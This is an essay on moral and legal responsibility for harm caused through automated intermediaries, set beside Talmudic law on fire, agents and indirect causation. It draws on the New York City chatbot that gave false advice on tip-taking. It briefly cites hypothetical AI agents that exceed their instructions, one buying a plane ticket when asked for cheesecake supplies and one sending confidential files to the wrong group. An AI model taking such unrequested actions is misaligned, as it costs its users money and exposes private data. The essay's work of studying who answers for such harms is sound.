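# Moral responsibility for harm done through automated intermediaries

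## What it means to be responsible for what a machine does

People often cause harm through automated intermediaries, which are things that carry on an act after the person has let go of it. Examples include a fire that the wind spreads across a boundary, a timer, a trap, and a computer program that has been given a task. The rabbis of the Talmud, Muslim jurists and English judges argued about who is responsible for such harm long before computers existed. The newest intermediary is the AI agent, an AI system that chooses and carries out its own steps towards a goal someone has given it. Some philosophers think such systems create a responsibility gap, where a harm seems to call for blame but nobody meets the conditions for it.

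A small case from New York City illustrates most of the difficulty. In October 2023 the city put MyCity, a chatbot that ran on Microsoft's AI service, on its official website to answer business owners' questions about rules and regulations. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reported that city officials promised "trusted information" from more than 2,000 of the city's web pages. When reporters asked the bot whether businesses could take a share of their workers' tips, it wrongly answered that they could. State law forbids an employer to "demand or accept, directly or indirectly, any part of the gratuities" an employee receives (New York State Senate, *Section 196-D Gratuities*).

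It is hard to know whether any employer acted on the answer, according to HackerNoon's *Businesses are being told to break the law*, a reprint of The Markup's first report. Suppose one did. A café owner asks the question, is told yes, and keeps a tenth of her staff's tips for six months. Her staff lose money, and nobody wanted that. She thought she was acting legally, the city meant to help small businesses, and Microsoft meant its customer's product to work.

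The developer designs and builds the system. Here that is Microsoft, at least for the underlying technology. The deployer puts the system into service for a purpose, as the city did. The user, here the café owner, gives it instructions on the occasion in question. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper from OpenAI, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues define nearly the same roles and point out that one company may hold several roles and several companies may share one, as in New York. Under *Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act, a "provider" is anyone who develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under their own name. A city that had a chatbot built and put its own name on it would be both provider and deployer.

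### Five things the word can mean

Who is responsible for the missing tips depends on what the speaker means by "responsible". Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, start from a list by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart and distinguish causal responsibility, the responsibilities of a role, legal liability and moral responsibility. Legal liability covers both paying for a harm and being guilty of a crime, which are different enough to count separately. The five senses are therefore having caused the harm, deserving blame for it, owing compensation, being criminally guilty, and having a duty to prevent a recurrence.

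Causal responsibility requires the least. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it was a necessary element in some set of conditions that together sufficed for the result. Microsoft's technology, the city's decision to publish the bot, the bot's answer and the owner's taking money from the jar all meet this test. So many things meet it that it can't settle other kinds of responsibility, and Porter and colleagues treat causation only as a precondition for liability and blame.

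The city is most plainly to blame, at least from April 2024. Within days of the first reports, Mayor Eric Adams conceded that the answers were "wrong in some areas" but kept the bot online, as Offenhartz reported in *New York City's AI chatbot* (2024). "Anyone that knows technology knows this is how it's done," he said. Before that week the city could say it didn't know about this particular fault, but it could hardly say it didn't know the bot might be wrong, because its own disclaimer warned that the bot might "occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased" information.

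The café owner owes the compensation. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. Labor Law Section 198*, an employee who wins a wage claim recovers the full underpayment, whatever the employer believed. Her belief affects only whether she owes a further sum of the same size, which she avoids if she proves she had a good-faith basis for thinking she had complied. The section gives the staff no claim against the city or Microsoft, since neither employed them.

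Criminal guilt could fall on yet another person, because criminal law normally requires a guilty state of mind as well as a forbidden act. The New York State Senate's *Section 198-A Criminal penalties* makes it a misdemeanor for an employer to withhold wages due, and for a company's officers to "knowingly permit" it, with a fine of $500 to $20,000 or up to a year in prison. Suppose the café is a company and the owner's co-director knew the tip rule from an earlier job and kept quiet. If the missing tips count as wages under that section, the co-director would be easier to convict than the owner, despite never having used the chatbot.

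The duty to prevent a recurrence belongs to whoever has the power to prevent it, even if that person had no part in the harm. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced that he would scrap the bot his predecessor had launched, and by February 4 the city had taken it down, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). His stated reason was money, as the bot was "functionally unusable" and cost around half a million dollars. Nobody would blame Mamdani for the tips that went missing in 2024, but people could fairly have blamed him for later ones if he had left the bot running.

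### Control and knowledge

Of the five senses of responsibility, blame has the oldest theory. In book III of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle observes that people praise and blame voluntary acts and pardon involuntary ones. An act is involuntary if it is compelled or done in ignorance of the particular circumstances. It is compelled when the cause lies outside the person and the person contributes nothing, as when a wind carries a man off. One of Aristotle's examples of ignorance is a man who meant only to show how a catapult worked and let it off. The two classical conditions for blame are the reverse of these excuses. The control condition requires that the person could have done otherwise, and the knowledge condition requires that the person knew, or could reasonably have foreseen, what the act would bring about.

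Aristotle does not accept every plea of ignorance. He notes that lawgivers punish people for not knowing laws that they ought to know and that are not difficult, and that they double the penalty for a drunk offender because he could have stayed sober. This counts against the café owner, since the tip rule is short and easy to look up. But she did try to find out by asking the government. That seems a much better excuse than not asking, though it weakened once the city added a warning against using the answers as legal advice.

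Aristotle also denies that people are excused because they later lose control of what they started. A man who has thrown a stone can't call it back, but it was in his power to throw it. Aristotle is discussing character there (a man who ruined his health by ignoring his doctors can't now simply choose to be well), but the point applies directly to automated intermediaries. If control at the moment of release is enough for responsibility, then "I could no longer stop it" is a poor defence, and the dispute is mostly about what the person could have foreseen at that moment.

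### Many hands

Aristotle's examples each involve one person, but in government dozens of officials contribute to a decision, and it is hard even in principle to say which of them is morally responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson 1980) rejects the two usual solutions, blaming by rank and blaming the group as a whole, and argues for judging each person by what they caused and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

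It is hard to hold people responsible in large organizations because so many excuses are available. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) considers the excuse that if I hadn't done it, someone else would have. If this excuse works for one official, it works for all of them, and nobody is responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the harm in the absence of any other sufficient act. He also argues that ignorance of a subordinate's specific mistake doesn't excuse an executive who should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. By this standard, the city's disclaimer is evidence against the city.

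Thompson admits that the harm may be greater than everyone's shares of blame combined. He proposes appointing particular people to oversee the organization's design and correct it, so that someone in particular is responsible if it fails again. He acknowledges that this adds to the number of people among whom responsibility is divided.

AI agents also increase the number of parties who may be responsible for a harm. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user who tells an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys a plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have required approval before purchases, the user could have withheld permission to spend money, and the airline could have asked for a human's consent. Each can blame the others. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) describes a more ordinary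 and more likely case, in which a user asks an agent to organize project materials and send an update, and the agent sends confidential files to the wrong group. The cause may be the vague instruction, the agent's planning, a plug-in that fetched too much, or settings that allowed these actions.

Unlike Thompson's cases, these also involve a split in knowledge. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) observe in *Regulating AI Agents* that the company behind a model usually understands the model better, while the deployer better understands the setting in which it will work. The makers of the tools an agent uses often know something that neither does, and they fall outside the main roles in the EU's AI Act. Together, these parties might have foreseen a harm that none could have foreseen alone, in which case applying the knowledge condition to each person separately excuses everyone.

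The opposite mistake is to put all the blame on the human nearest the accident. Porter and colleagues discuss this as the "moral crumple zone", named after the part of a car that absorbs the impact, and give the example of a doctor who acts on a wrong recommendation from a diagnostic tool. People do not always judge this way. In one experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged a case in which a malicious user told an AI system to hack bank accounts, and the system's developer had ignored the results of its own security evaluations. They rated the user as more of a cause than the developer, but the difference was not statistically significant.

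### From the stone to the learning program

Intermediaries also differ in how much they decide for themselves. A thrown stone decides nothing, since the throw and gravity fix its path. Neither does a fire, though its course depends on the weather after it is lit. A timer goes off at a moment chosen by whoever set it. Animals, unlike these, have wants of their own and pursue them. Children do too, and they also understand some of what adults tell them. Aristotle grants that animals and children act voluntarily but denies that they choose, because choice requires deliberation. A free adult deliberates and can refuse, so when such an adult's decision comes between one person's act and the harm, there is a strong case for shifting responsibility to that adult.

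Ranking them by predictability would give a different order. A fire is harder to predict than a timer or many dogs. The difference hardly matters for the older intermediaries, because nobody mistakes a fire for something that makes decisions.

Developers of a program that learns do not write out what it should do in each case. They train it, and it finds ways of reaching a goal that nobody spelled out. Farrar points out in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (2026) that no one at City Hall wrote code for the bot's answer about tips, and the bot did not always give the same response to the same query. An AI agent also does something that looks like deliberation as Aristotle describes it. Aristotle says a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, but takes that end as given and works back through the means to a first step he can take. An agent told to bake a cake works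 in much the same way, so by this measure it is close to an adult human.

Aristotle defines choice as deliberate *desire*, and whether a program desires anything is in dispute. Porter and colleagues argue that AI systems cannot be liable, because no legal system treats them as legal persons, and cannot be blamed, because they "cannot choose not to act as they do". Their argument against blame is a little hasty, since chatbots refuse some requests and carry out others, but many philosophers reach the same conclusion on the grounds that the systems lack consciousness or understanding.

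A program's place on the scale may even change with the task or setting. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine. It found suppliers for specialty drinks competently enough, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. A later version did much better in Anthropic's own offices, then lost over $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal* and gave away a PlayStation. A deployer who has seen such a system do one task like a capable adult therefore knows less than it might seem about how it will do the next.

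People usually look for the operator when a machine does harm, but *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that an autonomous system may have no human operator. Three Harvard scholars, Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, therefore set aside the question of what the program is. Their proposal, as Farrar describes it, borrows from medieval English law on animals and sorts AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone owns them. The New York chatbot is classed as a "Pomeranian", meaning that it is low in risk and has a clear owner, so the city must fix its mistakes and compensate anyone it harms. The proposal is practical and gives a victim someone to pursue, but it is much less help in deciding who deserves blame.

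### Three questions

Any case of harm through an automated intermediary, ancient or recent, raises the same three questions.

1. When was the person's act complete? If the city's act was the launch in October 2023, it acted without knowing about the tip answer. If leaving the bot online counts as acting again every day, then from April 2024 it acted with knowledge that the bot was giving false answers.
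2. What, if anything, breaks the link between the act and the harm? The café owner is a free adult, and her decision to dip into the jar stands between the city and her staff. On the other hand the city published the bot so that owners like her would rely on it, and it is odd to treat the expected use of a thing as an interruption.
3. Who shares the responsibility, and in which of the five senses? Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or company to answer for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes. That sets a minimum and leaves the division open. They suggest it should vary with the setting: if a hospital uses a diagnostic agent, more may fall on the doctor, and if a company sells the same agent to the public as an app, more may fall on the company.

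## Fire and released water in the Talmud

The Talmud combines the Mishnah, a law code from about 200 CE, with a record of several centuries of debate about it. Its sages argued at length about when a person's act is complete, and they disagreed about cases involving fire, running water and animals.

### Arrows or property

If a man lights a fire on his own land and an ordinary wind carries it into his neighbour's grain, he must pay for the grain. Two third-century sages, Rabbi Yohanan and Resh Lakish, agreed on this but disagreed about why. As translated in Hadran's *Bava Kamma 22*, Rabbi Yohanan compares a person's fire to his arrows, which makes the burning his own act, done at a distance. Resh Lakish compares it to his property, so he is responsible for the fire as he would be for his ox.

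The Talmud's anonymous editors point out an obvious weakness in each comparison. An arrow flies by the archer's own force, but a fire needs wind to spread. Unlike property, fire also isn't solid.

The editors then try to settle the matter with older rulings. In one, a dog snatches a cake with a hot coal stuck to it, carries it to a stack of grain and eats it there, and the stack burns. The dog's owner pays in full for the cake and half for the stack. The ruling fits Rabbi Yohanan's view that the fire is the dog's arrows, since an owner already pays half when his animal does damage by its force instead of its body, as when it kicks up pebbles. The ruling is harder for Resh Lakish to explain, because the coal belonged to the owner of the cake. He can explain it by supposing that the dog threw the coal, in which case the dog's owner pays half for the spot where it landed and nothing for the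 rest of the stack.

In another ruling, a camel carries so much flax that the load pokes into a shop, catches fire from the shopkeeper's lamp and burns down the building. The camel's owner pays, although the flame was never his. Resh Lakish has to explain this by saying that the camel rubbed burning flax against every part of the building, so that no fire spread by itself. But under the same ruling the shopkeeper pays if he had put his lamp outside, and if the camel lit every part of the building, its owner should be liable wherever the lamp was. Rav Huna bar Manoah, in the name of Rav Ika, resolves the difficulty by supposing that the camel had stopped to urinate and its owner couldn't move it.

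These replies are consistent but strained. Rav Ika's reasons for the two verdicts on the camel are more interesting because they have little to do with arrows or property. The camel's owner pays because he shouldn't have overloaded it, and the shopkeeper pays because he shouldn't have put his lamp in the street. One sage excuses the shopkeeper if it was a Hanukkah lamp, since religious law required him to put it there.

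A third ruling applies the comparison with arrows to murder. If someone sets fire to a stack with a slave tied to it and the slave dies, the fire-setter pays nothing for the stack, because he faces execution and the heavier penalty displaces the lighter one. If a person's fire is treated as his arrows, setting the fire counts as shooting the slave. Resh Lakish, who rejects that comparison, must suppose that the fire-setter set light to the slave's body directly.

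Rabbi Yohanan's comparison of fire to an arrow also has a difficulty. The sages read the Bible as exempting a fire-setter from paying for goods hidden inside whatever he burned, but an archer gets no such exemption. On the next page, in Sefaria's translation, the fourth-century sage Abaye answers with a case in which a man's fire is burning inside his courtyard when the fence falls down for an unrelated reason and the fire gets through. The man's arrows were already spent, so the damage next door does not count as his shot. The editors object that he should then owe nothing, even for goods in plain view. They conclude that Rabbi Yohanan must compare fire to a man's ox as well as to his arrows. The man is liable if he could have mended the fence and didn't, just as he would be if he let his ox wander off.

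A person can therefore be responsible for a fire because he lit it or because he failed to contain it. Similarly, New York City might be responsible for launching its chatbot or for leaving it online, and on Rabbi Yohanan's view both grounds can apply. His remaining disagreement with Resh Lakish is fairly modest. If the fire burns a person, only Rabbi Yohanan makes the fire-setter pay for pain, medical costs, lost livelihood and humiliation as well as the injury itself, as anyone must who wounds another with his own hands.

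Nobody can own a flame in the ordinary sense, so later readers asked what Resh Lakish could have meant. Yeshivat Har Etzion's lecture *Isho Mishum Momono* (2024) sets out two answers. The *Pnei Yehoshua*, an eighteenth-century commentary, bases the liability on negligence, because people must guard their fires as they guard their animals. But this does not explain why the case of the dog was a difficulty for Resh Lakish, since an owner who lets his dog run off with a hot coal is negligent whoever owns the coal. Rabbenu Peretz, a thirteenth-century French commentator, held instead that whoever lights a fire creates a hazard, like someone who digs a pit in a public road. This also explains an odd distinction in an earlier commentary. If a dog drags a burning coal along the ground, its owner is exempt, but if the dog lifts the coal and puts it down somewhere else, the owner pays, because the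 dog has ended one hazard and created another.

### First force and second force

Murder carries the death penalty in the Talmud, and in murder cases the sages required a much more direct link between the killer's act and the death. Under the Mishnah, in Sefaria's translation, a man is guilty if he holds someone under water until the victim drowns, but not if he pushes someone into water and the victim drowns despite being able to climb out.

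Rava, a fourth-century Babylonian sage, supplied most of the harder cases. If someone ties a man up where the sun is already beating down, and the man dies, the court executes the killer. It does not execute someone who ties a man up in the same spot before dawn, even though the sun is certain to rise, or someone who ties a man up and leaves him to starve. My Jewish Learning's *Sanhedrin 77* draws on Rashi, the eleventh-century commentator, and the later Tosafists to explain that the distinction depends on whether the dying has begun. A man in the sun is already exposed to what will kill him, but a man who has just been tied up isn't yet dangerously hungry.

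Rava also exempts someone who ties a man up in front of a lion. Rashi explains that the victim couldn't have escaped the lion anyway, while the Tosafists explain that the lion had not yet attacked. But if the man is tied up in front of mosquitoes and they kill him, Rava rules that the person who tied him up is executed. Rav Ashi exempts the killer even in that case, because mosquitoes come and go, and the ones that finish the man off may not be the ones that were present when he was tied up.

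Steinsaltz Center's *Sanhedrin Daf 77a* describes a man who pushes another into a pit with a ladder in it and then removes the ladder, and the victim dies there. The pusher is exempt because the victim could still climb out when he was pushed, and removing the ladder only took away a means of escape. Rava says the same of an archer who shoots at a man with a shield and then takes the shield away before the arrow arrives, which Rashi pictures as the archer outrunning his own arrow. In both cases one person does both acts for a single purpose, but the court judges each act separately and finds that neither is murder.

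In these discussions, a death is the killer's own act if his "force" caused it. That force can persist after an object changes direction. If a stone bounces off a wall and kills someone, the thrower is liable, because the strength of his throw carried it back. If he throws it upward and it comes down at a slant, he is still liable, though Rav Pappa concedes in Hadran's *Sanhedrin 78* that the force is by then weak. Rashi adds that if the stone falls straight back down, the thrower is exempt, because it is returning to the ground by itself. He thus makes liability for a stone thrown upward depend on the angle of its fall, whereas Aristotle held a man responsible for his stone because it had been in his power to throw it.

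Rav Pappa's ruling on water comes closest to the case of a machine. In it, someone ties a man up and diverts a stream onto him. If the victim lies right by the breach and the first rush drowns him, the water counts as the killer's arrows, and the court executes the killer. If the victim lies farther off and the water reaches him only after flowing on, he has died by "second force", which is merely indirect causation. The Jerusalem Talmud is earlier than the Babylonian, and its list of murders includes opening a water channel over someone and removing a roof so that the rain kills him. The list does not restrict these cases to first force, although Sefaria's notes do.

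The sages also considered force used by several people. If ten men beat someone to death with ten sticks, most of the sages exempt all ten, because none of them took the whole of a life. Rabbi Yehuda ben Beteira would convict the man who struck last, if they struck in turn, because he hastened the death. The majority's ruling has the result Thompson feared in cases of many hands, where nobody is guilty of a harm in which everybody took part.

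### The snake's venom

Under the Mishnah, a man who sets a dog or a snake on someone is exempt from execution. If he holds the snake and presses its fangs into the victim, Rabbi Yehuda convicts him, but the majority of the sages do not.

Rav Aha bar Yaakov traced the dispute to a disagreement about how a snake delivers its venom. Rabbi Yehuda thought that venom sits ready in the fangs, which makes the snake as passive as a poisoned dagger, so the court beheads the man and spares the snake. The majority thought that the snake expels the venom itself, so the court stones the snake and spares the man. Both sides accept that responsibility stops at the first thing that contributes a movement of its own, and they disagree only about whether the snake does.

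The majority were closer to the truth about the anatomy. Venom sits in glands, and muscles squeeze it out through the fangs. But it is very hard to believe that the man's guilt depends on how the venom comes out. He knows that the snake is deadly, he wants the victim dead, and he holds the fangs in place. He would be no better or worse if he had the anatomy quite wrong.

### Fire in someone else's hands

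Unlike snakes and streams, some human intermediaries can refuse. Under the Mishnah, if someone sends a fire by the hand of a competent adult, the carrier pays for the damage and the sender does not. If the carrier is a deaf-mute, a person of unsound mind or a minor (the sages treated all three as lacking legal capacity), the court makes nobody pay, but the sender is liable by the laws of Heaven.

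Resh Lakish reported a tradition that limits this exemption to a sender who hands over a coal, which the carrier then has to fan into a flame. A sender who hands over an open flame must pay, because the damage is clearly foreseeable. Rabbi Yohanan exempts even that sender, because the carrier's handling of the flame causes the blaze. He holds a sender liable only for supplying chopped wood, kindling and a lamp together, which amounts to starting the fire himself.

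Rabbi Yohanan's leniency follows from his comparison of fire to arrows, even though that view of fire sounds stricter. If a fire is the act of whoever shoots it, it becomes another person's arrow once that person picks it up. But a man who hands his ox to a child is still responsible for the ox. So a person who hands a hazard to someone else remains responsible if the hazard is treated as something he must look after, but not if it is treated as his act.

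When several competent people contribute to the harm, the last one is usually liable. According to Posen Library's *Mishnah Bava Kamma*, if one person brings the flame and another then brings the wood, the one who brought the wood is liable. If the wood came first, the one who brought the flame is liable. If somebody else fans the fire, that person is liable, but if the wind fans it, they are all exempt.

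A person who sends a competent carrier escapes responsibility for the harm, even though in most of Jewish law an agent's act counts as that of the person who sent him, so that a man can marry or divorce through a messenger. Sefaria's *The Algorithm Ate My Homework*, which excerpts the discussion in Kiddushin 42b, raises this problem and replies that there is no agency for wrongdoing. When the words of a master and a pupil conflict, one should obey the master. God has forbidden the act, so the carrier should have ignored the man who asked for it, and he made the act his own by going ahead.

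According to Fuchsberg Center's *Kiddushin, Daf Mem Gimmel, Part 3*, Shammai the Elder disagreed, holding that someone who orders a killing is liable for it. He cited the case of King David, who sent Uriah to die in battle. The prophet Nathan accused David of killing Uriah with the Ammonites' sword.

The argument from master and pupil applies only if the carrier can understand the prohibition and act on it, so it can't apply to a small child. The Mishnah still exempts both the sender and the child, which leaves the owner of the burned haystack with nobody to sue. Criminal lawyers later treated the sender in such cases as having acted himself, and called the carrier an innocent agent. The law of about 200 CE therefore had a responsibility gap, but only for compensation, since the sages did not doubt who had done wrong.

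### Grama and garmi

Later jurists grouped most of these exemptions under the name *grama*, indirect causation, for which courts usually impose no payment or punishment. In one example from Jewish Virtual Library's *Gerama and Garme*, a man puts a ladder by a pigeon loft, and a weasel climbs it and eats the pigeons. Din Online's *Indirect Damages* (2018) points out that grama is still forbidden. The exemption only concerns what he owes afterwards. If the weasel has not yet come, the court can make him remove the ladder or accept liability for whatever happens, even if removing it costs him money.

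*Garmi* is causation close enough to the harm that some authorities make the person who caused it pay. The usual example is burning someone's promissory note, which leaves the lender without his proof and probably without his money. The settled law is that the burner pays, though one sage thought he owed nothing, since he had destroyed only a piece of paper and the debt still existed.

Medieval jurists could not agree on what separates the note from the ladder, and Din Online lists their attempts:

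- Rashi thought there was no difference. Rabbi Meir made people pay for indirect damage, other sages did not, and the two words belong to the two sides.
- Some Tosafists said that in garmi the person does the damage himself, though indirectly, or that the damage comes at the same moment as the act.
- Another Tosafist, known as the Ritzva, said that garmi is a fine. The sages imposed it on common kinds of indirect harm so that people would not abuse the exemption to injure one another.
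- Nachmanides, who wrote a treatise on garmi in the thirteenth century, held that the duty to pay comes from biblical law itself.

If the Ritzva is right, the line between grama and garmi is a matter of policy and could change. Moses Isserles, a sixteenth-century Polish authority known as the Rema, changed it by ruling that people must pay for any indirect damage of a frequent and usual kind. The *Shakh*, a seventeenth-century commentary, firmly disagrees and limits the fine to the cases the sages mentioned.

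Judge Moshe Drori of the Jerusalem District Court later sided with the more flexible view. A company that had lost a tender to make mailboxes sued the Postal Authority over flaws in the process. In traditional terms its lost profits were grama, but Drori held the Authority liable. He relied on the Ritzva's theory that common harms call for a fine, reasoning that public bodies could otherwise ignore the rules on equal treatment without penalty.

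Shalom Albeck, who wrote the older part of the encyclopedia entry that Jewish Virtual Library reproduces, preferred to distinguish grama from garmi by foresight. On his account, grama is harm too remote to foresee. Garmi is harm that the first person should have foreseen but that came about through someone else's later negligence, and the sages disagreed about whether the second person's fault excuses the first. If he is right, this was an early dispute about intervening causes. But his theory fits the ladder case badly, because anyone who props a ladder against a pigeon loft when a weasel is nearby can foresee the harm.

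### Liable by the laws of Heaven

Rabbi Yehoshua listed four people whom no court will make pay but who are still liable by the laws of Heaven. The passage in Sefaria's *Talmud Tuesdays* explains why he needed to say so by giving each of the four an excuse that someone might otherwise have accepted.

- A man breaks down a shaky fence, and his neighbour's animal escapes. He could say that the fence was about to fall anyway.
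- A man bends his neighbour's standing grain towards a fire that will reach it only in an unusual wind. He could say that he had no way of knowing such a wind would come.
- A man hires false witnesses to help somebody else win a case. He could say that they should have listened to God instead of him.
- A man knows something that would help a litigant and keeps quiet. He could say that the other side might have sworn falsely whatever he did.

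Rabbi Yehoshua rejects all four excuses, and similar ones are still made today. The man at the fence reasons rather like Thompson's official, who says that if he hadn't done it someone else would have. The man who hired the witnesses relies on the same argument from master and pupil that frees the sender of a fire from liability in court. The editors evidently thought that an argument could stop a judge from ordering payment without clearing the person who makes it of blame.

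It is less certain that everyone who sends a competent agent is liable in the judgment of Heaven. Adler (2009) observes that the Mishnah mentions this liability only where the carrier lacks capacity, which suggests that the sender of a competent carrier is exempt even from Heaven's judgment. He cites a ruling by the Rema that someone who sends false witnesses is likewise exempt. Hiring false witnesses may be worse than asking them to testify, since the payment gives them a reason to lie.

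Yeshivat Har Etzion's *An Offender who is Exempt at Law but Liable Before Heaven* collects differing views on what a person liable before Heaven must do. Rashi, commenting on one such case, mentions God's punishment for someone who meant to do harm, but not payment. In the Tosefta, another early collection, Heaven does not forgive the offender until he pays. The Meiri, a Provençal scholar born in the thirteenth century, went further and called the payment a real debt. In his view, an offender who hasn't paid is holding someone else's money, which makes him a kind of robber, and the court won't accept him as a witness. Solomon Luria, a Polish authority of the sixteenth century, denied that a court could put any pressure on the offender, and would make a victim who seized the money give it back.

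Other authorities let the victim keep it, and an Israeli rabbinical court once followed them. As Jewish Virtual Library recounts, a wife had left her apartment empty instead of renting it out, and her husband claimed that this cost him money. The court classed the loss as grama, so it could not order her to pay. But it let him deduct the loss from her maintenance, because she was liable before Heaven and he already held the money. Many rabbinical courts now ask both parties to sign an arbitration agreement that lets the court award damages for grama.

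Medieval authorities also disagreed about careless harm. The Meiri limited liability before Heaven to people who cause harm on purpose, while others applied it even to people with good intentions. The man who bent the grain is a problem for the Meiri's view, because Rabbi Yehoshua rejects his excuse that he could not have known about the wind. One could reply that the man was hoping for the wind and is lying about it, but nothing in the editors' discussion suggests this.

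### Does force matter morally?

PaleoJudaica's *The Talmud and penalty for murder* (2017) quotes a columnist who sees in the murder cases the sages' reluctance to shed blood. On this reading, the sages defined murder as direct, premeditated and instantaneous killing because they wanted to execute almost nobody, and their discussion of force has no bearing on who is wicked.

Maimonides' twelfth-century code supports much of this. In Sefaria's *Mishneh Torah, Murderer and the Preservation of Life 2*, a man who hires a killer, sends his servants to kill or ties someone up before a lion is a shedder of blood who deserves death at God's hands. The king may execute him for the good of society, and so may the court in an emergency. If neither does, the court must have him beaten almost to death and imprisoned for years, so that others do not think, "Let me arrange to have my enemies killed the way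 so-and-so did". In the following chapter, *Rotzeach uShmirat Nefesh Chapter 3*, Maimonides exempts from execution both the man who leaves his victim to starve and the man who pulls up the ladder, but says that God will avenge the blood. He would not treat these people this way if he thought their indirect methods made them innocent.

Still, a dislike of executions can't explain everything. Rabbi Yohanan also used the idea of force to decide who pays for a burn, where no one faced execution, and it made the defendant's position worse. In the *Babylonian Talmud*, Rav Aha bar Rav even makes the law of murder harsher than the law of damages. He held that shutting a person up in a deadly place can be murder, while someone who does the same to an animal pays nothing, because the verse that extends liability to confinement concerns only murder.

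In the cases about money, the test of force seems to track what a person could foresee. Din Online explains that an ordinary wind counts as part of what the fire-setter did, but an unusually strong one does not. A person who lights a fire should expect the first and could easily fail to expect the second. The coal and the flame differ in the same way, at least for Resh Lakish, who makes the sender pay when the damage is obvious in advance. These distinctions are reasonable to consider when assigning blame, and they closely match the knowledge condition.

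In the murder cases, a death can be foreseeable without counting as the result of the killer's own force. A man who ties up his victim before dawn, leaving him to die in the sun's heat, escapes execution, even though sunrise is much more reliable than any wind. The best defence of this distinction is that the delay leaves time to prevent the death. If he ties the knots at midnight, he has hours to change his mind and a passer-by may cut the ropes, whereas the harm starts at once if he ties them at noon in full sun. The delay is an excellent reason to make him go back and untie the victim, much as a court can order someone to take down a ladder before the weasel arrives. But it doesn't make him less blameworthy if he does nothing, since he had all night to save his victim.

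## The Sabbath timer: when is a preset act performed?

From sunset on Friday until nightfall on Saturday, Jewish law forbids thirty-nine categories of labour, including kindling a fire, baking and grinding. But it allows some processes started earlier to continue. A person may light a lamp on Friday afternoon and read by it that evening, and the Sages even required people to light candles before the Sabbath. So the timing of an act can decide whether someone has broken the Sabbath, though it hardly matters when a neighbour's grain burns down.

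The *Nimukei Yosef*, a fifteenth-century commentary, raises the problem that if a person's fire is like his arrows, as Rabbi Yohanan held, then someone who lights a lamp on Friday seems to be lighting it again at every moment of the Sabbath. As All Daf's *Why Is One Liable for Fire?* paraphrases it, the Sabbath case looks even worse than the case of damage, because the person with the lamp intends it to burn on the Sabbath, whereas the man whose fire spread never meant to burn his neighbour's grain.

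The *Nimukei Yosef* answers that an archer's act is finished once the arrow leaves his hand, and that he is responsible for whatever it hits because of what he did when he released it. Two arguments support this. If the arrow's flight were a further act of his, he would have a good excuse for it, since he can't call the arrow back. And if a man lights a fire and dies before it reaches the grain, his estate still has to pay, although a dead man can't do anything. The act must therefore have taken place when he was negligent, and in the same way, lighting a lamp on Friday that burns into the Sabbath is an act performed on Friday.

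Both arguments are good. Anyone who replies to the first that the archer can't plead helplessness, because he brought it on himself, is already tracing the archer's responsibility back to the moment of release, as Aristotle did with the thrown stone.

The *Or Sameach*, a later commentary, objected by citing the fast of Tisha B'Av, which mourns the destruction of the Temple. As Mishnah Yomit explains, the enemy began the attack on the ninth of the month of Av, but most of the destruction came on the tenth. Rabbi Yohanan said that he would have put the fast on the tenth. If he thought that a fire is complete when someone lights it, he should have preferred the ninth. Tzvi Pesach Frank, a twentieth-century rabbi, replied that the *Nimukei Yosef* dated the liability, not the burning, to the moment of lighting. It would be absurd to say that a haystack was already ash when the coal touched it,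 and a day of mourning can reasonably mark the loss instead of the crime.

### Winnowing in the wind

Even if an act is complete at release, it may not count as the person's own when something else helps produce the result. In Hadran's *Bava Kamma 60*, a man blows on a fire while the wind is also blowing on it. He pays for the damage only if his breath alone would have been enough to spread the fire. The Talmud's editors find this odd, because a farmer who tosses grain into the air on the Sabbath so that the wind carries off the chaff has broken the Sabbath, even though he needed the wind too.

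Three sages resolve the difficulty by supposing different facts. Abaye supposes that the man blew from one side and the wind from the other, Rava that an unusual wind sprang up, and Rabbi Zeira that the man only breathed on the fire and warmed it. Rav Ashi accepts that the two cases work in the same way but says the law should treat them differently. On the Sabbath the Torah forbids planned, purposeful labour, so the farmer is liable if he set out to separate his grain and succeeded. In the law of damages, adding a breath to the wind is only *grama*, indirect causation, so the man doesn't pay.

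Rav Ashi's answer makes good sense if the two laws have different purposes. A court that orders payment needs to know whose force did the damage. The Sabbath is for resting from one's own projects, and a farmer who winnows all morning has not rested, even if the wind does much of the work.

But it isn't clear how far his principle extends. Rashi explains that the farmer is liable because he is pleased to have the wind's help, which suggests that any labour counts if a person deliberately lets it finish by itself. The Rosh, a later medieval authority, says that the farmer is liable because people mainly winnow by means of the wind. In his lecture *Tractate Shabbat, Chapter 1*, Rabbi Michael Abraham compares this with a later dispute about watermills. The *Magen Avraham* says that putting wheat into a watermill on the Sabbath breaks only a rabbinic rule, since the water does the grinding. The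 *Even HaOzer* and most other later authorities say that it breaks the Torah's own law, because a baker also just puts the bread in the oven and lets the heat do the rest, yet nobody doubts that he has baked. Abraham doesn't find this decisive, because baking always works that way, whereas people can grind wheat by hand.

Baking raises the question of timing again. Suppose someone puts bread in the oven so late on Saturday that it can't be ready before the Sabbath ends. The Rashash, another commentator, held that he has broken the Sabbath, because he completes the act by putting the bread in, just as a sower completes his before the seed takes root. This is much how the *Nimukei Yosef* treats an arrow. The *Minchat Chinukh* disagreed, because it treats the baking itself as part of the labour, which in this case finishes on a weekday.

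### Setting the timer on Friday

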